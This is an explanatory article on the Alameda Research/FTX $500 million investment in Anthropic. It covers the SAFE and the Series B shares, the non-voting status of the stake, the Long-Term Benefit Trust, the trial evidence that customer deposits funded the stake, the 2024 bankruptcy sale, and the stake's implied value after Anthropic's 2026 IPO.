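# Alameda Research's $500 million investment in Anthropic

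## How the money reached Anthropic

In October 2021 a company that Sam Bankman-Fried controlled paid about $500 million to Anthropic, an AI company less than a year old. Bankman-Fried was the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research. The payment supplied most of Anthropic's $580 million Series B, its second large funding round, which Anthropic announced on 29 April 2022. FTX and Alameda went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The administrators of the bankrupt companies sold the Anthropic shares in 2024. Anthropic later became one of the most valuable companies in the world. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed its initial public offering at $83 a share.

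### Bankman-Fried and his companies

Bankman-Fried was born in 1992 to two Stanford law professors, studied physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then worked as a trader at Jane Street, a quantitative trading firm. In 2017 he founded Alameda, which made its early money by buying cryptocurrency in one market and selling it at a higher price in another. Two years later he started FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money and cryptocurrency in order to trade. Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), a retrospective on the deal from the Chinese business press, puts FTX's peak valuation at $32 billion and Bankman-Fried's fortune, before he turned 30, at more than $10 billion.

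Bankman-Fried said publicly that he had gone into cryptocurrency to earn as much as he could and give it away. He belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good. Many effective altruists worry most about events that could wipe out humanity, such as a pandemic or an AI system that nobody can control. Through that concern, some of the movement's donors came into contact with a small group of AI researchers who shared it and needed a great deal of money.

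### Anthropic before the investment

Those researchers had come from OpenAI, then the best-known independent AI laboratory, where Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei had both been vice presidents. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) dates the launch of their new company to 2020, but Anthropic, the better authority on its own founding, dates it to the beginning of 2021. Anthropic had seven co-founders, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US regulator before selling shares to the public.

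In the spring of 2022 Anthropic had about 40 employees and an office in San Francisco, but it had not yet released its chatbot, Claude, or any other product to the public. Its staff had worked out in mathematical detail how some small language models behave, trained larger ones to be more "helpful and harmless", and released a dataset for other laboratories to use. They had also studied how large models can suddenly gain abilities as they grow, which they took as a reason to study safety on large models as well as small ones.

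Big models were expensive. SiliconANGLE illustrated the scale by describing the supercomputer that Microsoft hosted for OpenAI, which had 10,000 graphics cards and 285,000 processor cores. OpenAI had Microsoft's funding, and Google owned DeepMind, another leading laboratory. Anthropic had no such parent or partner, and Huxiu argues that Bankman-Fried's money sustained it during this period. That seems right as a description of Anthropic's cash holdings, but the size of the funding round doesn't show whether other investors would have provided the money instead.

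### The two funding rounds

A young company usually raises money in rounds named by letter. In each round, it creates new shares and sells them to investors at an agreed price. A lead investor normally negotiates the terms and puts in the largest sum, and others join on similar terms. Venture investors usually receive preferred stock, whose holders get paid before the holders of common stock if someone buys the company or it closes down. Each new round also dilutes earlier investors, who keep the same number of shares but own a smaller percentage of the company because there are more shares in total.

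Anthropic raised $124 million in its Series A in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part. Huxiu describes both as well-known investors from effective altruist circles, so Anthropic had backers from the movement before Bankman-Fried invested.

The Series B was almost five times as large. In its funding announcement Anthropic named Bankman-Fried as the lead investor and listed five other participants:

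- Caroline Ellison, whom Mathews (2023), in *Behind the scenes of week 2 of Sam Bankman-Fried’s trial*, identifies as the former chief executive of Bankman-Fried's hedge fund, meaning Alameda;
- Nishad Singh, one of Bankman-Fried's senior lieutenants at FTX;
- Jim McClave, for whom Anthropic gave no affiliation;
- Jaan Tallinn, returning from the Series A;
- the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss grantmaker that later took the name Polaris Ventures.

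Three of the six investors in the round were Bankman-Fried and two people who worked for him, Ellison and Singh. Anthropic did not publish how much each investor paid, but the $500 million was about 86% of the $580 million round, leaving $80 million for the other five together. It was also about 71% of the $704 million raised in that round and the Series A combined. Both percentages are minimums for the FTX circle as a whole, since they leave out whatever Ellison and Singh invested.

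Anthropic said it would spend the money on "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying and improving the safety of AI models that need a lot of computing power. Dario Amodei said the company would study how such systems improve predictably with size, as well as the abilities and safety problems that appear without warning. The company planned to hire, and it was setting up teams to work on policy and AI's effects on society. It had 40 employees, so the $580 million came to about $14.5 million per employee, most of it plainly for computers rather than salaries.

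### October 2021 or April 2022?

Alameda paid the $500 million in October 2021 and Anthropic announced the funding round about six months later, in April 2022, which is why both dates appear in accounts of the deal. The October date comes from reports by two cryptocurrency news outlets, Unchained and The Block. Both were covering a February 2024 motion in which the FTX companies asked the bankruptcy court for permission to sell their Anthropic stake, so the two reports are probably not independent.

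It is harder to say what Alameda received in October. One list of the FTX group's investments records a payment of $499,999,900 to Anthropic under a SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity". Under a SAFE, the investor pays at once but receives shares only when the company next sells preferred stock at a fixed price. The number of shares is the sum paid divided by that price, or by a lower price if the agreement included a discount or a cap on the company's valuation. Young companies like SAFEs because they can raise money without first agreeing on a valuation.

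A SAFE would explain the six-month gap. Alameda would have paid in October, and the agreement would have converted into Series B shares once Anthropic had set the price and the other investors had joined. The holding was certainly in shares by the time of the bankruptcy sale. Huxiu, relying on bankruptcy court documents, puts it at 44,539,240 shares of Series B preferred stock. Dividing the payment by that number gives about $11.23 a share, assuming Anthropic had not split its stock in between.

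The same list also gives some reason to doubt that the investment was a SAFE. The other SAFEs in it are for round sums, such as $35 million for the payments company Chipper Cash. Purchases of shares at a fixed price often fall slightly short of a round sum because a buyer cannot buy a fraction of a share. The group's purchase of stock in Mysten Labs, a software company, cost $99,999,843. The Anthropic payment was $100 short of half a billion, which looks more like a share purchase. Alameda's venture company may have bought Series B shares in October, at a first closing of the round, and Anthropic may have waited to announce the round until everyone else had paid, as startups often do. A SAFE that later became preferred stock is still the better explanation, because the investment is listed as a SAFE and a $100 shortfall is weak evidence against that. But this relies on one entry in one list,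 so without the signed agreement it is only likely.

Huxiu reports the stake as about 13.56% and dates it to October 2021. If the October payment bought a SAFE, Bankman-Fried's side did not yet own any percentage of Anthropic, and the 13.56% must describe its holding after the shares were issued. Paying $500 million for a stake of that size values the whole company at roughly $3.7 billion.

Dilution then did its work. By January 2024 the stake was down to 7.84% on a fully diluted basis, Unchained reported, which means counting all options and convertible securities as if they were already shares. Nobody had sold anything. For a fixed number of shares to drop from 13.56% to 7.84% of a company, the total number of shares has to grow by about 73%. (This assumes that both percentages use the same way of counting, and Huxiu does not give the basis for the earlier one.)

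### Who the investor was

Sources differ on whether the investor was Bankman-Fried, FTX, Alameda or Clifton Bay. The legal holder of the stake was Clifton Bay Investments LLC, formerly Alameda Research Ventures LLC.

Clifton Bay's older name explains why so many accounts, including Huxiu's, credit Alameda with the investment. Alameda Research LLC, the trading firm, was a separate company, though the shorthand is fair. John J. Ray III, who took charge of the bankrupt businesses in November 2022, sorted them into four groups and put Clifton Bay in a different group from the trading firm and from FTX's American exchange.

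"FTX" became the usual label after the collapse, when more than a hundred companies went through bankruptcy together in a case under the name of FTX Trading Ltd. Unchained loosely calls Clifton Bay an FTX subsidiary. Clifton Bay belonged to the wider group that people called FTX, but Ray did not place it under the exchange. Anthropic's announcement in April 2022 named Bankman-Fried, with his title as chief executive of FTX, and mentioned neither Alameda nor Clifton Bay. A reader at the time could easily have concluded that Bankman-Fried was investing his own money, or that the exchange was the investor.

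Bankman-Fried controlled all of these companies, so in practice he made the decision, whichever company was named on the paperwork. The name mattered once the companies were bankrupt, because the legal holder had the right to sell the shares, but it did not settle whose money had paid for them. In February 2024, a group of FTX customers opposed the terms of the proposed sale in *Limited Objection* (Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek and Rabitte, 2024). They cited testimony from Bankman-Fried's trial that the $500 million had come from customers' deposits.

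### Why he invested

Bankman-Fried talked about the investment in an interview with *The New York Times*, published on 16 November 2026, a few days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Grigera Naón (2026) summarized the interview for *Fortune* in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, attributing Bankman-Fried's interest partly to his connection to Dario Amodei. The two men moved in the same technology circles and shared a concern about the risks of powerful AI. Mutual acquaintances, whom Grigera Naón does not name, introduced them shortly after Amodei left OpenAI. Since Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021, the introduction probably came some months before the money did.

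This is reasonable evidence of how the two men met, but weaker evidence of what Bankman-Fried wanted. The newspaper gives the explanation secondhand. The only opinion Grigera Naón attributes to Bankman-Fried himself is frustration with the administrators who sold the shares. He was also speaking from prison five years after the event, when it was clear how much the investment would have earned.

Still, the account fits what he was saying about himself in 2021. A person who feared dangerous AI and meant to give his fortune away had two reasons to invest in a laboratory focused on safety. The money would fund research he thought important, and if the company did well he would have more to donate. However, the shares carried no vote, so he had little formal say over how Anthropic used the money.

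Sam Bankman-Fried's companies seem to have recorded the purchase as a financial investment rather than a charitable one. In the list of the group's investments, Anthropic is the second-largest entry, after a stake in the bitcoin-mining company Genesis Digital Assets, and it appears among crypto exchanges, tokens and venture funds. A few much smaller entries are labelled "Foundation", apparently because the group connected those purchases with its charitable arm. They include a $6 million stake in a company called Alvea and $10 million for Wave, a mobile money business. The Anthropic entry doesn't have this label and is categorized only as AI.

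## Votes, board seats and influence over the company

An investor who supplies most of a company's money usually gets some say in how it operates. Formal power can come from votes attached to the shares, a board seat, or a contract that lets the investor block certain decisions. Investors can also have informal influence, because managers tend to listen to the person most likely to fund them again and to people they know and trust. Bankman-Fried seems to have had almost no formal power over Anthropic. His informal influence is harder to judge, though he was in a good position to have some until FTX collapsed.

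### The evidence that the shares had no votes

In March 2024, while the FTX estate was selling the stake, CNBC reported that the shares "don't come with voting rights", citing unnamed people who knew about the sale. An investor in Anthropic's Series A has also described FTX's purchase as $500 million of non-voting shares, and Dario Amodei has said that he did not give Bankman-Fried votes or a board seat. These accounts agree, but Amodei and the investor both have some interest in playing down the influence of Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud.

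A contract would be better evidence. The closest public one is Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), which John J. Ray III signed when the estate sold most of the shares. It identifies the shares as Series B preferred stock and has no terms on votes or on conversion into another kind of stock. It lists a voting agreement among the documents that governed Clifton Bay's rights and duties as an investor. This doesn't establish that the shares could vote, because voting agreements often also oblige holders to go along with a sale of the company that others have approved, which gives companies a reason to ask non-voting holders to sign them too.

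The same list includes an "M-SAFE" dated 5 October 2021, so Alameda's payment that month bought a SAFE. The parties amended its purchase agreement on 4 March 2022 and again on 27 April, two days before Anthropic announced the Series B. The amendments could have changed the voting terms, the price or just a deadline. A SAFE holder is not yet a stockholder and normally has no vote, so for about six months there were no votes to withhold from Alameda.

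Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the charter it files with the state of Delaware, sets the rights of each kind of share. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 analysis by a website that monitors AI companies, quotes passages that exclude "Non-Voting Preferred Stock" from several shareholder votes. This category matches the descriptions of the FTX shares, but the quoted passages don't show which investors' shares were in it.

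The shares very likely had no ordinary votes. Delaware law gives the holders of a class or series a vote on charter amendments that would single out their shares for worse treatment, even if the charter otherwise denies them a vote. Clifton Bay held most of the Series B, so it could probably have blocked such a change. This would have protected its investment but would not have let Bankman-Fried choose directors or decide what Anthropic built.

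### How much of Anthropic he owned

Grigera Naón, citing *The New York Times*, puts the original stake at 13.5%, which agrees with Huxiu's 13.56%. That again implies a valuation of about $3.7 billion, but other published figures for the round are $3.4 billion and $4 billion. These two may be the same valuation before and after adding the $580 million raised in the round ("pre-money" and "post-money"), since $4 billion minus $580 million is $3.42 billion.

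That still leaves a gap, since $500 million would buy only 12.5% of a company worth $4 billion. The likely reason is that people counted different shares. Valuations often include shares set aside for employees but not yet issued, and an investor's percentage may leave those out. A broker's table, Forge's *Anthropic stock*, uses Anthropic's charters to estimate the post-money valuation at $4.02 billion. However, its Series B total is $981.5 million, about $400 million more than Anthropic announced in April 2022, and its investor list adds Google. Without the extra $400 million, the estimate falls to about $3.6 billion, so $3.7 billion for the original round is reasonable.

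Forge is more reliable on prices and share counts than on investors' names. It lists FTX Ventures among the investors in a May 2023 round, six months after FTX went bankrupt. But its Series B price of $11.23 a share matches Alameda's payment divided by its share count, which suggests that the SAFE converted at the Series B price, with no discount for paying early.

Clifton Bay's 44.5 million shares would be 13.56% of a company with about 328 million shares. For the same holding to be 7.84% in January 2024, the total must have been about 568 million, or 240 million more. The additional Series B shares, the May 2023 round and a sale to Google in October 2023 account for roughly 111 million of the increase. Most of the rest was probably employee options and convertible securities. If the 13.56% figure excluded these, the real dilution was smaller than the two percentages imply.

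The 13.5% also understates how much power voting shares could have given Bankman-Fried. Venture investors who hold preferred stock commonly make some decisions as a group, without the founders and employees who own common stock. By Forge's share counts, Alameda's venture company owned about 44% of Anthropic's preferred stock after the April 2022 round. If those shares had carried votes, Bankman-Fried would have needed few allies to control any decision that the preferred holders made by majority.

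### Board seats and contractual rights

There is no public evidence that Bankman-Fried, or anyone acting for FTX, sat on Anthropic's board, although a lead investor would often ask for a seat.

By 2024 the charter provided for five directors. According to AI Lab Watch, one seat belonged to the "Electing Preferred Holders" and another to the holders of voting common stock. A separate trust would fill the other three. AI Lab Watch could not tell who the Electing Preferred Holders were, but they probably did not include investors with non-voting shares.

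Less is known about the investors' contractual rights. Clifton Bay listed an investors' rights agreement and an agreement on first refusal and co-sale, both dated January 2024. Investors' rights agreements usually entitle larger investors to receive financial information and buy shares in later rounds, and some require investor approval for certain decisions. Anthropic has not published its version, but under its March 2025 charter, some matters in the agreement may need approval from either the director elected by the preferred holders or 61% of the serving directors. This may give a director a veto, but a non-voting shareholder could not use it. A private side letter could have given Bankman-Fried more rights, but none has come to light.

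The contracts gave Anthropic considerable power over its investor. Anthropic (2026) warned the public in February that any transfer of its stock without board approval is void. Similar limits applied to the FTX stake in 2024. Bankruptcy courts can let an estate sell property free of other people's claims, but the estate's sale agreement kept Anthropic's transfer restrictions and provided for its consent. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, summarizing CNBC, reports that the founders could reject buyers, although they did not run the sale. Anthropic ruled out Saudi money, citing national security.

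### Could FTX's creditors have taken control?

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, some effective altruists asked online whether its creditors might end up controlling Anthropic. The question was reasonable at the time because Anthropic had not published its valuation or the terms of the shares, and $500 million was a very large sum for so small a company. If Anthropic had been worth less than $1 billion after the investment, Alameda would have owned more than half of it.

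Others in the discussion replied that companies very rarely sell more than half of themselves in one round. They also cited a report of a $4 billion valuation, at which all the Series B investors together would own about 14%. One person suggested that the shares might have no votes, and later evidence supports that.

The creditors had no votes and nothing close to a majority stake. To gain control, they would have needed voting shares and a much larger stake, or a group of allies. Clifton Bay owned the shares directly, and Ray managed them for the creditors. His job was to turn them into cash. The March 2024 stage of the sale alone divided shares among two dozen buyers. The largest bought 16.7 million shares, about 2.9% of the company on the January 2024 share count.

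A more realistic danger was that the stake would go to the wrong buyer. A competitor or a foreign government could have wanted a large holding for reasons other than profit, perhaps to gain access to information or a closer relationship with the company. Anthropic's right to refuse buyers removed much of that risk, as its exclusion of Saudi investors shows.

### Dependence on one funder

A shareholder without votes can still have a lot of influence over a company that expects to need more of his money. As of April 2022, Alameda had supplied about 71% of the money Anthropic had raised in its two rounds. Anthropic planned to train larger models, which would cost more, and Bankman-Fried was still one of the richest people in cryptocurrency, so Amodei would have had good reason to keep him happy.

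Personal ties may have strengthened any informal influence Bankman-Fried had. Two of his colleagues had also invested, and he moved in the same effective altruist circles as several other backers. He may also have felt little need for control because he already agreed with the founders about AI risk. No public evidence shows him trying to influence Anthropic's research, hiring or product decisions. But informal influence often leaves no record, since a founder may avoid a decision that they expect their main backer to dislike.

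Alameda paid the whole $500 million at the start, which reduced Bankman-Fried's leverage because he could not threaten to hold back a later installment. He could only refuse to invest again, and after November 2022 he had nothing left to invest.

Anthropic replaced him as a source of money fairly quickly. The table uses Forge's figures for each sale of preferred stock except the original Series B, where it uses Anthropic's announced total. The dates are when the shares appear in Forge's record, which may be later than when the investors paid.

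| Date | Investment | Amount | Alameda's share of the total so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2022 | Series B as announced | $580 million | 71% |
| February 2023 | Additional Series B, with Google | about $400 million | 45% |
| May 2023 | Series C, with Google and Spark Capital | $446 million | 32% |
| October 2023 | Series D, from Google | $1.05 billion | 19% |
| March 2024 | More Series D, with Amazon, Google and Spark | $270 million | 17% |
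| November 2024 | Series E, from Amazon | $2.77 billion | 9% |

The share prices are also decent evidence that Anthropic could attract other money in 2023. Investors in May 2023 paid $11.23 a share, exactly what Alameda had paid, even though Anthropic had lost its largest backer in a public scandal. By October 2023 Google was paying $30. The prices are much weaker evidence that Anthropic could have attracted other money in October 2021, because the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made investors far more interested in AI companies.

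Anthropic then came to rely on Google and Amazon, which also hold non-voting shares but can still have influence because they are business partners as well as investors. With more large funders, though, each has less power to set conditions. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) named six co-leaders for its Series H round. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the total Anthropic had raised by the time of its IPO filing at $141 billion, of which Alameda's $500 million is less than 0.4%.

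### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic later created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to limit the power of investors in general. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds Class T shares, which have no economic value but let the trustees elect directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, a majority. They also receive advance notice of certain important board actions.

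The charter scheduled the final step for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. A reader quoted this clause in the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. AI Lab Watch puts the final step in November 2024, so the board must have made that determination by about March 2024. Alameda's money would then have been at most about 8% of the total. The table's figure of 17% is much higher, probably because it leaves out convertible notes that had not yet become shares.

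Critics have questioned how independent the Trust really is. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points to a provision that lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch later found the thresholds in the charter. Until November 2025, stockholders could amend the charter's provisions on the Trust in one of two ways:

- with a majority of the founders' voting common stock, a majority of the Series A and a majority of the other voting preferred stock;
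- with 75% of all the voting stock.

After that date, the thresholds for the founders' stock and the other voting preferred stock each rose to 75%, and the alternative threshold rose to 85% of all voting stock. At least 75% of the board also had to agree. Non-voting preferred stock did not count toward any of these thresholds. If Clifton Bay's shares were non-voting, neither the FTX estate nor a buyer who received the same shares could have helped to weaken the Trust. If they carried votes, they would have been a significant part of the other voting preferred stock.

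AI Lab Watch considered the charter mildly reassuring but kept its main concerns, partly because Anthropic had not published the separate agreement that governs the Trust.

### The share classes of 2026

Anthropic described a more elaborate structure in its October 2026 IPO filing. Class A shares, the kind it sold to the public, have one vote each. A single Class F share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

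Under this structure, an investor with 13.5% of the ordinary voting shares would have only about 6.7% of the votes on general matters, and no vote on the Trust's directors. No source says Bankman-Fried's investment led Anthropic to adopt either the Trust or these share classes.

Class N is the closest modern equivalent to what Alameda held. It has the same economic rights as Class A but no votes, except where the law requires them. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner, such as Google or Amazon, sells it to an unaffiliated party.

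If the FTX shares had a similar term, the 2024 sale would have created new voting shareholders. There is mild evidence that they did not. CNBC described the stock on sale as non-voting and did not mention buyers gaining votes. Under the sale agreement, each buyer also accepted the "obligations and limitations" that had applied to Clifton Bay, which suggests that a voting restriction would have passed to the buyer with the shares. But if the charter provided for automatic conversion, a general clause in a sale contract would not have overridden it. The charter dated 29 January 2024, which was in force at the time of the sale, should show whether it did.

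## Customer money, the bankruptcy sale and the later value of the shares

FTX promised customers that it kept their deposits safe and did not invest them. But Alameda spent a large part of the deposits, and there is strong evidence that this money paid for the Anthropic stake.

### How deposits reached Alameda

Some customers who thought they were sending money to FTX were sending it to Alameda. According to *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), the appeals court opinion upholding Bankman-Fried's conviction, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, Gary Wang, testified that some deposits "went into Alameda's bank account instead". Alameda could also take money from the exchange, because Wang and Bankman-Fried had written special privileges into FTX's code that gave it a $65 billion line of credit. When Alameda withdrew more than it had put in, the difference came from other customers'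 deposits.

Bankman-Fried's lawyers pointed out that FTX offered margin trading, in which customers borrow from and lend to one another, so some customers had agreed to temporarily give up the use of their assets. Parker replied that other customers had not agreed to this and that nobody had agreed to a transfer to Alameda under false pretenses.

Peter Easton, an accounting professor at Notre Dame, analyzed the companies' bank records for the prosecution. In *FTX Failure*, a set of conference slides based on the trial exhibits, he reports that FTX owed customers $11.3 billion in ordinary currency in June 2022, but the FTX and Alameda bank accounts held only $2.3 billion. He lists the $500 million invested in Anthropic among the uses of the missing $9 billion. It was less than 6% of that total, and less than the $600 million that went to the venture firm K5.

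### Tracing the $500 million

Easton's testimony about Anthropic covers barely a page of the trial transcript, which Kavuri and colleagues attached to their objection to the bankruptcy sale. Prosecutors showed the jury an internal message in which Bankman-Fried suggested wiring $500 million to Anthropic from an Alameda Research Ventures account. Easton then testified that customers' money went through several Alameda accounts that accepted deposits, then into an Alameda account that did not hold customer funds, and from there to Anthropic.

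For other investments, Easton had to work out the customers' share by subtraction, because the accounts also contained money from elsewhere. Before the $300 million payment to K5, for example, $765 million had come in from customers and $127 million from other sources. Even if all $127 million had gone to K5, at least $173 million of the payment must have come from customers. Easton described the Anthropic payment as a $500 million transfer of customer funds and did not mention any other money. This is a stronger conclusion, but his spoken testimony gives readers less evidence to check it against.

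In July 2021, three months before the payment to Anthropic, one Alameda account on the exchange was already $1.8 billion below zero, according to Easton's slides. This makes it hard to believe that Alameda paid Anthropic from its own funds and spent the deposits on something else, though someone could argue this because the money was mixed in a shared account. Unchained's *SBF Trial Day 11* describes the defense lawyer David Lisner questioning how Easton had treated the internal account that recorded customers' deposits. But during a private discussion with the judge about political donations, another defense lawyer, Mark Cohen, said the defense had "no objection to the tracing analysis".

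Kavuri and colleagues go further and say that Bankman-Fried admitted on the witness stand that customers' deposits had bought the stake. According to Parker's summary of the testimony, however, Bankman-Fried denied taking customer funds and said he believed Alameda had enough assets to pay everyone back. Both accounts could be right if he accepted that the money came from customers but thought of it as a loan. The guilty verdict doesn't resolve this, since the jury did not have to decide whose money had paid for each investment. Even so, customers' money very probably paid for all or nearly all of the Anthropic stake.

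### Keeping the stake's value from the jury

The trial began in October 2023, while Anthropic was negotiating with investors at a reported valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion. News stories suggested that the stake might help repay FTX's customers, and the defense wanted the jury to hear about it. In a three-page letter, *United States v. Samuel Bankman-Fried* (2023), prosecutors asked the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, to exclude the subject.

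Prosecutors argued that a fraud is complete once someone takes money by deceit, so it makes no difference whether the person later earns enough to return it. They said the evidence could only suggest that the victims would get their money back, which Kaplan had already ruled irrelevant. Prosecutors also warned that the jury would need a "mini trial" on what the bankrupt companies' assets were worth. They called private valuations speculative and cited FTX itself as the obvious example, since investors had valued it at about $32 billion in 2022 and its shares were now worth nothing.

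Prosecutors portrayed Bankman-Fried's investments as reckless, and Caroline Ellison testified that he habitually judged bets by expected value, the average result after weighting each outcome by its probability. Blockworks' *SBF defense petitions court to let them bring up Anthropic investment* reports his lawyers' argument that Anthropic's rise was important context for that testimony. This was a narrower argument than "everyone will be repaid", and it had some force, because a jury that hears only about the failures may think worse of the person who made the bets. But one big success, picked out afterward, is weak evidence that the bets were sensible when he made them, and it has no bearing on whether he was entitled to use the money.

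Kaplan sided with the prosecutors on 11 October, after the jury had left for the day. CoinDesk's *Did Caroline Ellison and SBF cook Alameda’s books to save the world?* (2023) reports that he compared the defense's argument to excusing someone who steals a million dollars from the Federal Reserve, buys lottery tickets and wins.

Bankman-Fried raised the issue again on appeal, pointing out that the Anthropic investment had come to be worth between $1 billion and $1.4 billion, according to Courthouse News' *Second Circuit denies Sam Bankman-Fried's bid to overturn FTX crypto fraud conviction*. The appeals court rejected the argument in June 2026. Parker agreed with Kaplan that events after the misappropriation were irrelevant, and relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2025 that a fraud conviction does not require the victim to lose money overall.

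Bankman-Fried's strongest complaint about the trial was that Kaplan had let prosecutors argue that the victims' money was gone for good while stopping him from showing what the investments were worth. Parker assumed, without deciding, that the prosecutors had gone too far, but found that this could not have changed the verdict because the other evidence was so strong. Kaplan had also refused a new trial in April 2026. He noted that Bankman-Fried had once conceded that much the same facts were "irrelevant, speculative, and unduly prejudicial". White's *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* links to the passage, which White quotes in an earlier post.

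### Why the estate had shares to sell

The simplest reason the FTX estate did not ask Anthropic to return any customer money is that Alameda had received shares in exchange for its investment. Under section 541 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a bankrupt company's estate includes "all legal or equitable interests of the debtor in property" when the case begins. Clifton Bay owned Anthropic shares when it filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, so the shares went into its estate.

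Section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code lets an estate reverse a payment made in the two years before the bankruptcy if the debtor meant to defraud its creditors, or if it was insolvent and received much less than the payment was worth. The October 2021 payment fell within that period. However, the section protects a recipient who acted in good faith, to the extent that it gave value in return. Anthropic had given Alameda a SAFE for the money and would presumably have relied on this defense. Recipients of gifts are in a weaker position because they gave nothing back, which helps to explain why John J. Ray III spent much of 2023 trying to recover FTX's donations, as CoinDesk described.

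The estate has not publicly explained why it did not sue Anthropic, but it had little to gain. A successful claim would have been for about $500 million, and the estate would probably have had to give up its shares, which were worth more than twice that by early 2024.

The harder legal question was whether the shares belonged to the estate or to FTX's customers. In their February 2024 objection, Kavuri and colleagues reasoned as follows:

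- FTX's terms of service left customers as the owners of what they deposited.
- Alameda used those deposits to buy the Anthropic stake, as Easton's tracing showed.
- The estate therefore held the shares in a "constructive trust", which a court can impose on property that someone has bought with another person's money.
- Section 541 excludes property in which the debtor has only bare legal title, and an estate can sell only what belongs to it.

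The second step was well supported. The first was more difficult, because it depended on how a court read the terms of service and on whether customers could still identify their own deposits after Alameda had mixed them together. Any gain on the shares would go to customers if they owned them, or to a pool for all the creditors if the estate did. The objectors also wanted advance notice of any sale, the chance to bid with what FTX owed them instead of cash, and a separate account for the proceeds. The bankruptcy judge allowed the estate to sell the shares.

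### The sale

The estate had first offered the stake to buyers in 2023 but paused the process that June. The pause benefited the estate, because a sale at the price of Anthropic's May 2023 round would have recovered no more than the original $500 million.

In February 2024 the estate asked the court for permission to sell the shares all at once or in parts, whenever it chose. Blockworks valued the stake at about $1.4 billion, based on an $18 billion valuation that Anthropic had sought in December. The judge approved the request, and on 22 March the estate filed agreements to sell shares worth $884 million. At $30 a share, the price Google had paid in October 2023, this was about 29.5 million shares, or two-thirds of the stake.

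There were 24 buyers, according to EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026). The largest was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which paid nearly $500 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* links the company to Mubadala, an investment company of the Abu Dhabi government, so Anthropic's reported exclusion of Saudi buyers evidently did not cover every Gulf state. Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer, paid nearly $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity paid more than $44 million. Grigera Naón also names the Ford Foundation as a buyer of FTX's Anthropic shares.

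The estate later sold the other 15 million shares. At the same $30 each, they would have brought in about $450 million, which agrees with the published total of $1.34 billion for all 44.54 million shares. The total was 2.7 times what Alameda had paid, a profit of about $840 million. It was about 5% less than the $1.4 billion estimate from February, a modest discount for such a large block that buyers could not easily resell.

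### What the shares would be worth now

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026), they opened above $111, against an offer price of $83, and fell to around $97 within minutes. They closed at $97.17, according to Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), which values the former FTX stake at $43.28 billion.

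Multiplying 44.54 million shares by $97.17 gives only $4.33 billion. Basis Desk's figure requires 445.4 million shares, so Basis Desk assumes a stock split that gave holders ten new Anthropic shares for each old one. Anthropic's market value suggests a large split. Tangermann puts it at over $1.3 trillion, which at $97 a share means more than 13 billion shares, compared with about 568 million in January 2024. Issuing shares to new investors and employees could not plausibly explain a more than twentyfold increase in under three years.

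That comparison doesn't prove that the ratio is exactly ten, and Anthropic's prospectus is the proper source for it. But Grigera Naón's published estimate of $35 billion for the FTX shares is also consistent with a ten-for-one split, because 445.4 million shares at $78, the top of the price range before the offering, come to $34.7 billion. The table assumes that split.

| Event | Price per share | Shares | Value | Multiple of cost |
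| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alameda's purchase | $11.23 | 44.54 million | $500 million | 1 |
| Estate's sale, 2024 | $30 | 44.54 million | $1.34 billion | 2.7 |
| Public offering price | $83 | 445.4 million | $37.0 billion | 74 |
| Close on 19 November 2026 | $97.17 | 445.4 million | $43.3 billion | 87 |

Adjusted to the new shares, the estate sold its stake for $3 a share. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading, about 32 times as much. Nobody could have sold the whole stake that day for $43.3 billion, its value at the closing price, because selling that much stock at once would have pushed the price down. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering, the largest in history, raised $81.3 billion, so such a sale would have been more than half its size.

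Some published estimates are much higher because they ignore dilution. EconoTimes multiplied the January 2024 stake of 7.84% by a possible valuation of $1.5 trillion to get $117.6 billion. An earlier estimate of $75 billion used the same method with a valuation of about $960 billion. But Anthropic raised tens of billions of dollars after January 2024 by issuing new shares, which would have diluted the stake much further. EconoTimes acknowledges that its calculation ignores this. On the first day of trading, 445.4 million shares were about 3.3% of the company. Applying 7.84% to the same $1.3 trillion market value would give $102 billion, more than double the value of those shares.

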